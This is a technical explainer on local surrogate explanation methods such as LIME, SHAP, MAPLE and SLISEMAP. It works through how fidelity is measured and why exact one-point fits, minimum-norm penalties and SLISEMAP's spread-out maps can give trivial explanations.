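# Trivial solutions and overfitting in local explanation models

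## What is a local explanation model, and how is its fit measured?

A local explanation model, also called a local surrogate, is a simple model that imitates a complex machine-learning model around one data point. It is a standard tool of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies how people can understand complex models. The complex model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and predictions, but the steps between them are too many or too complex to trace. Examples include deep neural networks and random forests, which average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. The local model is usually linear, and people read its coefficients as the explanation. That reading is safe only if the local model behaves like the black box at more than a handful of points. Otherwise the two can agree perfectly for reasons unrelated to how the black box works, which the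 literature treats as trivial solutions or overfitting.

Take a black box that prices flats. For a flat of 80 square metres, ten minutes' walk from a station, it predicts €300,000. A local model for that flat might be

price = 180,000 + 2,000 × area − 4,000 × minutes,

which also comes to €300,000. Around this flat, then, an extra square metre adds about €2,000 to the predicted price, and an extra minute's walk takes off about €4,000. These are facts about the black box, which may be quite wrong about the housing market; a faithful local model reproduces its mistakes. Nor need the coefficients hold for a flat five times the size.

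*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) gives a local explanation of a model that predicts Boston house prices, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of one. At the chosen point, the number of rooms has a coefficient of 0.2 and the distance to employment centres has a coefficient of −0.4. A district one standard deviation further from employment centres would get a predicted price about 0.4 standard deviations lower.

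### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known way to produce such a model. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the black box's outputs. In this report, a local model's own point is the data point it is meant to explain.

LIME first perturbs the input, in this case by generating several thousand flats with different areas and walking times. For numeric tabular data, the software draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation, so the generated flats cluster around the average flat rather than the one being explained. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* calls this choice problematic. LIME then queries the black box for the price of each generated flat and uses these prices as labels, so no sales or surveys are needed.

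The third step makes the model local. Each sample $z$ receives a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the own point $x$:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The number $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A sample at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.02, so the far samples hardly count. (How to choose $\sigma$ is a hard question with a section of its own below.)

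Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted samples, with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients so that a person can understand it. Because finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, Ribeiro and colleagues select features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of the selected features by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 samples, the whole procedure took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees.

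The mechanism is easiest to see in text, where a perturbation just deletes words. The chapter *LIME* uses the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree classifies as spam with probability 0.99. In the variants printed there, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is kept and drops to 0.17 when it is deleted. Each variant is weighted by the share of words it keeps, so a variant with six of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86 and one with four gets 0.57. The fitted model gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient and gives "visit" and the smiley coefficients of zero, which matches the tree's behavior on this comment.

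For tabular data, LIME by default divides continuous features into brackets, usually quartiles. Each coefficient then measures the effect of being in the same bracket as the instance being explained, so a coefficient for floor area is no longer a price per square metre.

### SHAP

The other widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It treats each feature as a switch. When the switch is on, the feature keeps its value at the own point; when it is off, the feature's value counts as unknown, and in practice the software fills in background values from the data. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages that change over all possible orders. The averages are Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a joint payoff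 among players. They form a linear model of the switches,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i, \qquad z'_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_i$ the share of feature $i$. With every switch on, the sum equals the black box's prediction at the own point exactly.

A SHAP value therefore differs from a slope. Suppose the pricing model is exactly the linear formula above, its two features are independent, and the average flat has 70 square metres and a 15-minute walk. The average prediction is then €260,000. The area contributes 2,000 × (80 − 70) = €20,000, and the walk contributes −4,000 × (10 − 15) = €20,000. Walking time has a negative slope but a positive SHAP value because this flat's walk is shorter than average.

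Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the explanation matches the model exactly at the point being explained, absent features get no credit, and a feature doesn't lose credit when its contribution grows. Their theorem assumes a choice of what the prediction should be when some features are missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice changes the result.

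### One objective, two kinds of neighbourhood

These methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, write LIME, the regression form of SHAP (Kernel SHAP) and a third method, MAPLE, as versions of one minimisation problem. Write $f$ for the black box, $g_i$ for the local model of data point $x_i$, and $\ell$ for a loss such as the squared difference. The local model is then the one that minimises

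$$\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) + \Omega(g_i).$$

The sum runs over the neighbours $x_j$, the points that the local model has to fit. The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much each neighbour counts, and the penalty $\Omega$ discourages complicated models.

MAPLE (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018, *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*) takes its neighbours from the training data. SLISEMAP (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022, *SLISEMAP*) does too, but it arranges all data points on a map and fits each local model to the points nearby on that map.

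| Method | Neighbours | What sets a neighbour's weight | Penalty or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | synthetic samples | distance from the own point | at most $K$ non-zero coefficients |
| Kernel SHAP | the own point with some features switched off | the number of features left on | none |
| MAPLE | real training points | how often a random forest puts both points in the same leaf | only the features the forest ranks highest |
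| SLISEMAP | real data points | distance on the map | Lasso penalty |

Kernel SHAP has the same form as the template, but its weights are not based on closeness to the point being explained. Lundberg and Lee derived them so that the regression returns Shapley values, and the weight is infinite both when all switches are on and when all are off.

The second column of the table matters most for what follows. Synthetic neighbours are easy to generate, so an analyst who wants a steadier fit can draw another ten thousand and query the black box again. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, give two further reasons for generating points. The training data may be unavailable, and a denser sample makes the imitation more accurate.

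LIME's samples can be unrealistic because it draws each feature separately and so ignores correlations. It can produce, for example, a one-room flat of 300 square metres. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, argue that black boxes are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, so explanations built on such inputs may be arbitrary. In one of their examples, the data lie in two narrow bands with nothing in between. Two black boxes can classify all of these data equally well but differ in the gap, so samples from the gap yield different explanations for the two. In their physics example, an invented particle jet may violate conservation of energy. They concede that an explanation based on the gap is still perfectly accurate about the black box. Such an explanation may matter a good deal to a user who will meet inputs like these,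 but little to one who won't.

SLISE uses only real data points. It forces a linear model through the point being explained and looks for the largest set of other points that the same model predicts within a chosen tolerance. Real points preserve the correlations and physical constraints in the data, but their number is limited. The Boston data have 506 rows, and the neighbourhood of any one row may contain a few dozen. A linear model with a dozen coefficients can easily overfit so few points.

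### Measuring the fit

How well a local model imitates the black box is its fidelity, and the loss between the two is its fidelity error. The error can refer to two different places. At the own points, averaged over $n$ data points with one local model each, it is

$$E_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g_i(x_i), f(x_i)\big).$$

Over a neighbourhood of the $k$ nearest points it is

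$$E_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big),$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. With synthetic samples, an average over random draws near $x_i$ replaces the inner sum. In the example of the flats the own-point error is zero, since both models give €300,000. For a flat of 90 square metres at the same distance from the station, the local model gives €320,000. If the black box gives €312,000, the local model is €8,000 out, and only the neighbourhood error registers it.

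The second formula better matches the purpose of an explanation. A coefficient is a claim about what the black box would do if an input changed. Plumb and colleagues therefore argue in the MAPLE paper that the test should change the input and compare the two predictions. This is easy because the analyst can choose the black box's inputs.

Some papers use "fidelity" for a measure of error and others for a measure of accuracy, so readers comparing them need to check whether higher or lower is better. The SLISEMAP paper and Plumb and colleagues' paper on regularising black boxes both call a loss "fidelity", so lower is better. Laugel and colleagues use "local fidelity" for a measure of accuracy, where higher is better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the share of the black box's variance that the local model accounts for, which is at most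 one and can be negative. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022) uses "infidelity" for the average error and "fidelity" for a correlation. Koriche and colleagues use the term "fidelity error", which makes it clear that lower is better.

The two errors can rank methods differently. Björklund and colleagues, in the SLISEMAP paper, compared several methods on a black box trained on the Boston data. SLISEMAP, SLISE and SHAP all had an own-point error of 0.00. LIME scored 0.26, or 0.16 without the brackets, both worse than the 0.11 of a single linear model for the entire data set. LIME has this error because it spreads its fit over thousands of samples and doesn't have to pass through the own point. SHAP and SLISE pass through it by construction, so their perfect scores are not evidence that their coefficients are right. Forcing a model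 through the own point can also increase its error nearby. Koriche and colleagues, whose own method has this constraint, found that LIME sometimes has the lower error over the neighbourhood, and they attribute this to LIME not having the constraint.

### Overfitting, underfitting and held-out data

A model overfits when it matches peculiarities of the points used to fit it and then does badly on others. It underfits when it is too simple, or the points are too varied, for it to match even those points. A local model can overfit to the few points that happen to lie in its neighbourhood. Measurement noise, the usual source of overfitting in statistics, is absent here because a black box normally returns the same output for the same input. Plumb and colleagues note the extreme case for the linear models they fit during training, where having fewer sampled points than features makes the error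 on those points zero, whatever the black box does.

The usual safeguard is to test the fit on held-out data, points that the analyst did not use for fitting. This is easy with synthetic neighbourhoods, because the analyst can generate new points and query the original model for its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating LIME's faithfulness on the same samples used to fit it, which does little harm with thousands of samples and a few coefficients. With thirty real neighbours, this would be badly misleading, but setting some aside for testing would leave fewer for fitting.

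Björklund and colleagues ran such a test on SLISEMAP. They set aside 1,000 points from each of their large data sets, fitted the method to growing samples of the rest, and then added the unseen points. The local models overfitted when the samples were small, but for most data sets a couple of hundred points were enough to bring the own-point error on new data close to the error on the data used for fitting. The test is less strict than it sounds, because SLISEMAP uses the black box's prediction for a new point to place that point on the map and fit its local model, so the point helps shape the model that is then tested on it.

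Any score that tests a local model only at the point it explains is flawed in some way, because the correct output there is known before the test. Stricter checks test the model on new points nearby or measure its coverage, which is the share of all data points that it predicts closely enough.

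## How can a local model fit its own data point perfectly and explain nothing?

Take a black box simple enough to write down, one that multiplies its two inputs: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. At the own point (2, 1) it returns 2. An analyst who wants a linear model that agrees with it there, and asks for nothing more, needs two coefficients that satisfy

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 2.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs solve it, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4). All three have an own-point error of exactly zero, but they contradict one another as explanations. If (1, 0) is right, the prediction depends on $x_1$ alone, whereas if (0, 2) is right, $x_1$ is irrelevant.

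The first three models give different predictions as soon as the inputs change. The table adds a fourth model, the tangent $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, which has the same value and slopes as the black box at (2, 1).

| Point | Black box | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.8, 0.4) | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), own point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1.5) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| (2.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
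| (2.5, 1.5) | 3.75 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Mean absolute error at the three new points | – | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The pair (1, 0) is right when only $x_1$ moves but misses the whole effect of $x_2$, and the reverse holds for (0, 2). The tangent is exact when only one input moves and off by 0.25 when both do. It is also one of the exact fits at (2, 1), since allowing an intercept only adds a third unknown to the same equation. Requiring an exact fit at the point therefore allows the good answer but gives no reason to choose it.

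The problem grows with the number of features. With thirty coefficients, an analyst can set twenty-nine to any values and adjust the last one to make the sum correct, provided its feature isn't zero. Koriche and colleagues, who require explanations to be exact at the point being explained, describe the solutions geometrically as a hyperplane. They code every feature as −1 or +1, so no feature is ever zero and any few features can fit the point exactly without the rest. With twenty features and a limit of three, there are 1,140 selections of three, each with its own exact explanations.

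In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a black box assigns a loan applicant an interest rate of 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, but +5 and +3 would fit this applicant just as exactly. Koriche and colleagues therefore choose among the exact fits by their performance on other samples. They also set aside the degenerate case of a zero prediction, which a model with all-zero coefficients fits perfectly.

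### What a penalty on the coefficients selects

The usual remedy for an equation with too many solutions is to take the smallest one. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, and Lasso the sum of their absolute values. Either penalty selects a single solution in the example, but that solution has little to do with the black box.

Start with ridge. Any coefficient vector splits into a part that points along the input $x$ and a part at right angles to it. The right-angled part adds nothing to the prediction $w \cdot x$ and makes the vector longer, so the shortest exact fit has none of it. Writing $y$ for the prediction $f(x)$, this leaves

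$$w = \frac{y}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x.$$

At (2, 1) the formula gives (0.8, 0.4), the third pair in the table. These coefficients are the input multiplied by 0.4. Feature $x_1$ gets twice the coefficient of $x_2$ because its value is twice as large, even though the black box's slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ changes the denominator to $\lVert x\rVert^2+\lambda$, which shrinks both coefficients without changing their ratio.

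For the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), a one-line inequality settles the matter:

$$|y| = \Big|\sum_j w_j x_j\Big| \le \max_j |x_j| \cdot \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The sum of absolute coefficients in an exact fit therefore cannot fall below $|y|/\max_j|x_j|$. An exact fit reaches that minimum by putting all its weight on the feature with the largest absolute value. If several features tie, as they all do under the −1/+1 coding, the weight can be split among them in any way that gives their contributions the same sign. At (2, 1), the coefficient pair (1, 0) has the smallest sum, 1, compared with 1.2 and 2 for the other two pairs. It looks like an exemplary explanation, with one feature and a round coefficient, but it has the largest average error in the table.

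The flat from the previous section (80 square metres, a ten-minute walk, €300,000) shows how arbitrary this is. Without an intercept, the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm uses only area, at €3,750 per square metre. If the walk is recorded in seconds, the largest number in the row becomes 600, so the fit uses only the walk, at €500 per second. The black box hasn't changed, but the fit now implies that an extra minute on foot adds €30,000 to the price, whereas in the earlier formula it took €4,000 off.

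Rescaling all features to a common spread would remove the dependence on units. The weight would then go to the flat's most unusual feature. That sounds more plausible as an explanation, but the black box still plays no part in the choice. If the penalty excludes the intercept, the local model can fit perfectly with zero penalty by setting the intercept to 300,000 and every coefficient to zero, which clearly explains nothing.

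*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers these cases. Suppose a user already knows the prediction for their own data point. An explanation is trivial if it rules out none of the functions that make the same prediction there. Highlighting the input's largest coordinate is trivial in this sense. So is repeating the prediction as its own explanation, even though the repetition is perfectly faithful and meets many published criteria for good explanations.

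Both minimum-norm fits are trivial too, because their formulas contain only $x$ and $f(x)$. A black box that returns 2 everywhere gets the same coefficients at (2, 1) as one that multiplies its inputs or one that computes $x_1^2 - 2x_2$.

### An identity that holds for every function

Nothing in the ridge formula depends on which point the analyst starts from. Give every point $x$ its own coefficients, $w(x) = f(x)\,x/\lVert x\rVert^2$, and it follows that

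$$f(x) = w(x)\cdot x \qquad \text{for every } x \neq 0.$$

(At $x=0$ the right-hand side is zero, so a non-zero prediction there needs an intercept.) The identity holds for any $f$, whether it is a neural network or a table of random numbers. An analyst could explain an entire data set this way and report an own-point error of zero without checking what the black box does when an input changes. That error is no evidence that an explanation is right, because the formula achieves it for every black box while ignoring almost everything about it.

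Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) reached the same identity in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* while designing a predictor of the form $\theta(x)\cdot x$, in which a neural network computes new coefficients $\theta(x)$ for each input. They observe that without further constraints, such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same warning about the whole family of such models, noting that using a separate component to output contributions doesn't make them meaningful.

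The product rule shows what goes wrong. The slope of $w(x)\cdot x$ with respect to feature $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = w_j(x) + \sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

A reader who takes $w_j$ as the effect of feature $j$ ignores the sum, which accounts for how the coefficients change with the input. In the worked example, the ridge coefficients are (0.8, 0.4) and the true slopes are (1, 2), so the ignored part is (0.2, 1.6). For $x_2$, the ignored part is four times the reported coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require coefficients that vary slowly between nearby inputs and approximate the gradient.

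Statisticians know this difficulty from models that give each patient or region its own parameters. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review from July 2026, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) call estimating a separate parameter vector from a single observation "ill-posed without structural regularization". A problem is ill-posed when, for example, it has no unique solution. For the 506 rows of the Boston housing data, separate local models with twelve coefficients each have 6,072 unknowns in total, but requiring each model to fit its own point exactly gives only 506 equations.

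Yao and colleagues list smoothness, sparsity, shared representations and latent groups as kinds of structure that can help. The L1 penalty makes the fit at (2, 1) sparse and unique, which resolves the ill-posedness in a narrow sense, but the fit is still worthless. Structure helps when it brings in information from other observations, as it does when a method makes neighbouring points have similar coefficients.

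### Why should an explanation of one decision hold anywhere else?

A defender of one-point fits could object to testing a local model on points it was never meant to explain. Someone refused a loan wants to know the reason for that refusal, not whether the explanation also suits the next applicant. Björklund and colleagues themselves say that an explanation that is good for one data item may be useless for others, and they call this an obvious disadvantage of local explanations. If this disadvantage is unavoidable, the defender could argue, a local model should not have to pass such a test.

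A coefficient describes how the prediction changes when an input changes, so a local explanation has to hold for at least some points besides its own. The coefficients for an 80-square-metre flat should also apply to a flat of 81 square metres, though the objection is right that they needn't apply to a castle. Similarly, a refused applicant who asks whether a higher income would have helped is asking about an application they never made. Without any claims about other inputs, the explanation would give the applicant only the prediction, which they already had.

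Definitions in the field already require a local model to fit more than its own data point. Ribeiro and colleagues judge whether an explanation is "locally faithful" over LIME's weighted samples. *ABLE* (2025), which presents a newer method of the same kind, defines fidelity as capturing the black box's behaviour in the immediate vicinity of the input.

In local regression, an analyst fits a small linear model around each point and uses only its prediction at that point. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, contrast this with explanation, where each local model has to perform well over a whole neighbourhood. The standards differ because local regression estimates an unknown value from noisy data, which makes accuracy at a single point useful, whereas an explainer can get the value at that point by querying the black box.

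People use SHAP values to answer questions about change, even though the values are meant as shares of the prediction and not as slopes. Defending a local model's numbers as shares therefore doesn't rule out the same use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio.

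The multiplying black box shows why that inference fails. Let the two inputs be independent, with averages of 3 and 1, so that the average prediction is 3. At (2, 1), the SHAP value of $x_1$ is −1 and that of $x_2$ is 0, and adding them to the average gives the correct prediction: 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. Yet raising $x_1$ raises the prediction, even though its SHAP value is negative, and raising $x_2$ raises it faster. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is zero only because $x_2$ is at its average.

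Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on methods whose scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and its average, and which treat features separately when the black box does. SHAP and integrated gradients (a method that adds up slopes along a path from a reference input) are two examples. If the class of possible functions is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear ones, any attribution score is compatible with any behaviour of the black box near the point being explained. In the worst case, a user who sees only the score cannot do better than random guessing about whether the prediction would rise or fall.

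Worst cases can be rare, so they also trained neural networks on real data and compared the scores with what happened when they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. They also showed that the gradient reliably separates features that matter from features that don't if the change is small enough. These results make the shares a poor answer to the applicant's question, though not a wrong account of how the prediction differs from the average.

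Even when a model must also hold at other points, more than one explanation can be correct. In a toy example from Björklund and colleagues, the black box returns the largest of three inputs, and the data fall into three groups according to which input is largest. A point whose first two inputs tie for largest fits two groups equally well, and "the prediction equals $x_1$" and "the prediction equals $x_2$" are both good explanations of it. Each also holds for a whole group of other points, unlike the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 2) above.

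### A narrow neighbourhood is not a trivial one

The tangent also describes a very small region, but its slopes are not arbitrary like the pair (1, 0), because an analyst can find them only by looking at the black box around the local model's own point. For example, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 moves the prediction from 2 to 2.02, and dividing the second change by the first gives a slope of 2. Another black box would give other slopes. A one-point fit uses no values around the point, so only a penalty or convention chosen by the analyst can single out one set of coefficients.

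The errors of the two models also shrink at different rates. If $x_2$ rises by a small step $h$, the black box's output rises by $2h$ and the output of the model (1, 0) doesn't change. Halving the step halves the error, but the model still misses the entire change. The tangent's error is the product of the steps in the two inputs, which approaches zero faster than the steps do. More generally, if the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the tangent's error at distance $r$ is at most $\beta r^2/2$. Here $\beta = 1$, and at (2.5, 1.5), where $r^2 = 0.5$, the bound is 0.25, which equals the error in the table.

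If the black box is continuous, a local model that fits its own data point exactly also has a small error very close to that point. At (2, 1.01) the model (1, 0) is only 0.02 out, or 1% of the prediction, so a model can have a low error over a tiny neighbourhood even if it ignores an input altogether. A better measure is the share of the black box's local variation that the model accounts for. If both inputs vary independently and by the same small amount, that share approaches 0.2 for (1, 0), 0.8 for (0, 2), 0.48 for (0.8, 0.4) and 1 for the tangent as the neighbourhood shrinks. Yao and colleagues give a weighted version of this measure and ask analysts to report it along with the neighbourhood they used.

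LIME can produce either a trivial explanation or an informative one. For images, it creates perturbations by switching off segments of the picture at random. As the kernel width goes to zero, nearly all the weight falls on the intact picture, which by itself leaves the coefficients undetermined. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that pictures with a single segment missing still keep enough weight to determine the fit. In the limit, each coefficient becomes the drop in the prediction when that one segment is removed. This explanation is extremely local, but it does reflect the black box's behavior.

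A ridge penalty can dominate the fit when the samples have very small weights. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) examines LIME at its default kernel width for images, 0.25. With twenty segments, a sample missing one segment has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a sample missing half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The chance that a random sample is missing at most one segment is about 2 in 100,000. The penalty therefore outweighs nearly all the evidence, and the coefficients shrink towards zero. In one example, two runs with different random seeds and 16,384 samples each gave explanations whose similarity was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

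Günther and colleagues show that a gradient rules out some functions, so it isn't trivial, but it may reveal nothing about the black box even a short distance away. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, yet its slope at zero is 11. The tangent there predicts 1.1 at $x = 0.1$, where the function is about 0.09. They count a gradient as informative only if it leaves a less complex set of candidate functions, and to guarantee this they need limits on both how steep the black box can be and how fast its slope can change.

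Even an accurate tangent may cover a region that contains almost no data. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) constructs a classifier on data arranged in concentric spheres, where every locally linear explanation either has a large error or applies to a share of the data that shrinks exponentially with the number of features. An auditor would need an impractically large number of data points to find even a few inside such a region. The paper suggests that something similar happens with real images, where people often judge an explanation by whether it looks right, without checking which other images it applies to.

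## What happens when the method also chooses which data points are neighbours?

LIME and MAPLE choose each point's neighbours before they fit a local model, so an analyst who suspects a one-point fit can widen the neighbourhood and refit. SLISEMAP chooses the neighbours during fitting. It adjusts both the local models and the positions of the data points on a map, usually two-dimensional, until nearby points share a model.

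Letting the method choose neighbours is sensible, because two flats of similar size and location may follow different rules inside the black box, while a studio and a villa may follow the same one. A method that can move the points can group them by rule, which distances between inputs cannot do. However, it can also get a perfect score without grouping them at all, by placing every point so far from the others that each local model has only one point to fit.

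### How SLISEMAP fits models and draws the map

Let $z_i$ be the position of data point $i$ on the map, and let $D_{ij}$ be the ordinary straight-line distance between $z_i$ and $z_j$. Björklund and colleagues turn the distances into weights with a softmax, a function that makes a set of positive numbers sum to one:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-D_{ik}}}.$$

Suppose a map holds three points, and the second and third lie at distances 1 and 3 from the first. The first point's local model then gives 71% of its weight to the first point itself, 26% to the second and 3.5% to the third. No other point can get more weight than the model's own point, which is at distance zero, but points at exactly the same spot get equal weight.

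SLISEMAP looks for the positions and local models that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Omega(g_i).$$

The double sum is the data loss, and $\Omega$ is a Lasso penalty on the coefficients. LIME and MAPLE follow the same template, except that here the weights depend on positions that the optimiser can change. The formula depends on these positions only through the distances between them, so rotating the map does not change the loss and its axes have no meaning. For regression, $\ell$ is the squared difference. For classifiers, Björklund and colleagues either use a bounded distance between the two sets of class probabilities or convert the probabilities to log-odds and treat the task as regression.

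The one remaining condition is that the map's radius, the root mean square distance of its points from the origin, must equal a number the analyst sets in advance.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Place the points according to the first two principal components of the data (the two directions in which the inputs vary most) and scale the map to the required radius.
2. Hold the map still and fit all the local models.
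3. Move each point to the position on the map where the local models predict it best, and give it a copy of the model found there.
4. Adjust all positions and coefficients together with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops improving.

Step 3 is a heuristic for escaping local optima, arrangements that no small change improves although a better one exists. A point that starts among the wrong neighbours may have to cross a stretch of map where every model predicts it badly, and an optimiser that only takes steps that reduce the loss won't move it across. The heuristic lets the point jump over that stretch. For a point with inputs $x$, it computes the loss $\ell_j$ of every local model $g_j$ at $x$, averages these losses around each occupied position $k$ with the weights $W_{kj}$, and picks the position with the lowest average.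 Averaging reduces the influence of any one model that fits the point by luck.

### A case where it works

Björklund and colleagues introduce SLISEMAP with the toy black box from the previous section, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. They draw 99 data points with four independent, normally distributed inputs. The black box does not use the fourth. A map of the principal components shows a shapeless cloud because the inputs are pure noise. SLISEMAP, with ordinary linear regression for the local models, separates the points into three clusters according to which of the first three inputs is largest. The local model in each cluster returns that input. The predictions have the same distribution in all three clusters, so the map has grouped the points by local model rather than by predicted value.

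Sorting the points into clusters cuts the data loss by a factor of about 20. The best single linear model for this black box gives each of the three inputs a coefficient of one third. Its mean squared error is about 0.23, or 40% of the variance of the predictions, which adds up to a data loss of about 22 over 99 points. If the points instead form three equal clusters at the corners of a triangle with a radius of 3.5, the clusters are 6.1 units apart, and each local model gives only about 0.5% of its weight to points outside its cluster. Its mean squared error on those points is about 2.4, but because those points get so little weight, the data loss over all 99 models is about 1.1.

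Björklund and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on synthetic data with three hidden linear rules, where the three groups of points overlap heavily in their inputs. The data had 400 points and 15 features. For each point, they measured what share of its neighbours, defined as the nearest fifth of the points on the map, followed the same rule. The share was 0.89 for SLISEMAP and between 0.34 and 0.40 for ten other map-making methods, including t-SNE and UMAP, barely above the one third expected by chance. Those ten could hardly have done better, because nearly all of them use only the inputs.

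The escape heuristic was essential here. Without it, the share fell to 0.38 and the loss rose from about 85 to 495, although a run took 3 seconds instead of 21. The results were mixed on the Boston house prices, where the local models fitted the recorded prices themselves. Runs without the heuristic had a slightly lower loss on average (7.65 against 7.91, a difference well within the variation between runs) but a higher error over neighbours (0.05 against 0.02), so a lower loss did not mean better local models.

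The number of neighbours that share a point's hidden rule is better evidence than the error over neighbours, because the three rules were fixed before any method produced a map. In the synthetic test, the error over neighbours was 0.13 for SLISEMAP and above 7 for all ten rivals, but SLISEMAP had placed the points to make that error small. A method that chooses its own neighbours also determines which points a neighbourhood test uses.

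### The spread-out solution

Remove the condition on the radius and consider any map on which no two points coincide. Multiply all its coordinates by a factor $s$. The distance from a point to itself stays at zero, while every other distance grows in proportion to $s$, so that

$$W_{ii} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-sD_{ik}}} \;\to\; 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{ij} \to 0 \quad (j \neq i)$$

as $s$ grows. The matrix of weights tends to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Of the double sum only the terms $\ell(g_i(x_i), f(x_i))$ survive. Each local model now has only its own point to fit, so every one of these terms can be zero. The data loss therefore tends to zero for any black box and from any starting map. This is the spread-out solution. It combines $n$ of the one-point fits from the previous section, with a map that conveys nothing about which points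 belong together. The Lasso penalty keeps the total loss slightly above zero, but it only steers each model towards the arbitrary one-feature fits described there.

If all $n$ points lie at the same distance $D$ from one another, each point's weight on itself is $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-D})$.

| Distance between any two points | Own weight, 100 points | Own weight, 1,000 points | Own weight, 10,000 points |
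|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

This is an idealisation, since at most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, but it shows how abrupt the change is. With 1,000 points, a distance of 3.5 leaves 97% of the weight with other points, and a distance of 14 leaves them 0.1%. Each point's own weight reaches half at $D = \ln(n-1)$, which is about 4.6 for 100 points and 9.2 for 10,000. A hundred times as much data requires only twice the distance, so a large data set offers little protection if the map can grow freely.

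An optimiser doesn't have to stumble on this solution by accident, because the slope of the loss usually leads there. Keep the coefficients of local model $i$ fixed and stretch the map. The rate at which the model's weighted loss changes is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\sum_j W_{ij}\,\ell_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}_{W_i}\!\big(D_{ij},\, \ell_{ij}\big),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss of model $i$ at point $j$ and the covariance uses the weights $W_{ij}$. The loss falls whenever the model predicts distant points worse than near ones. But that is exactly what one expects of a good local model! A map that has sorted its points well therefore gains from expanding, and nothing in the data loss says when to stop.

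The escape heuristic does not protect against the trivial solution, because it searches for positions with lower loss and the trivial solution already has the lowest loss available. When the points are spread out on the map, each point's own model fits it perfectly and has nearly all the weight at its position. No other position gives a lower error, so the heuristic leaves the point where it is.

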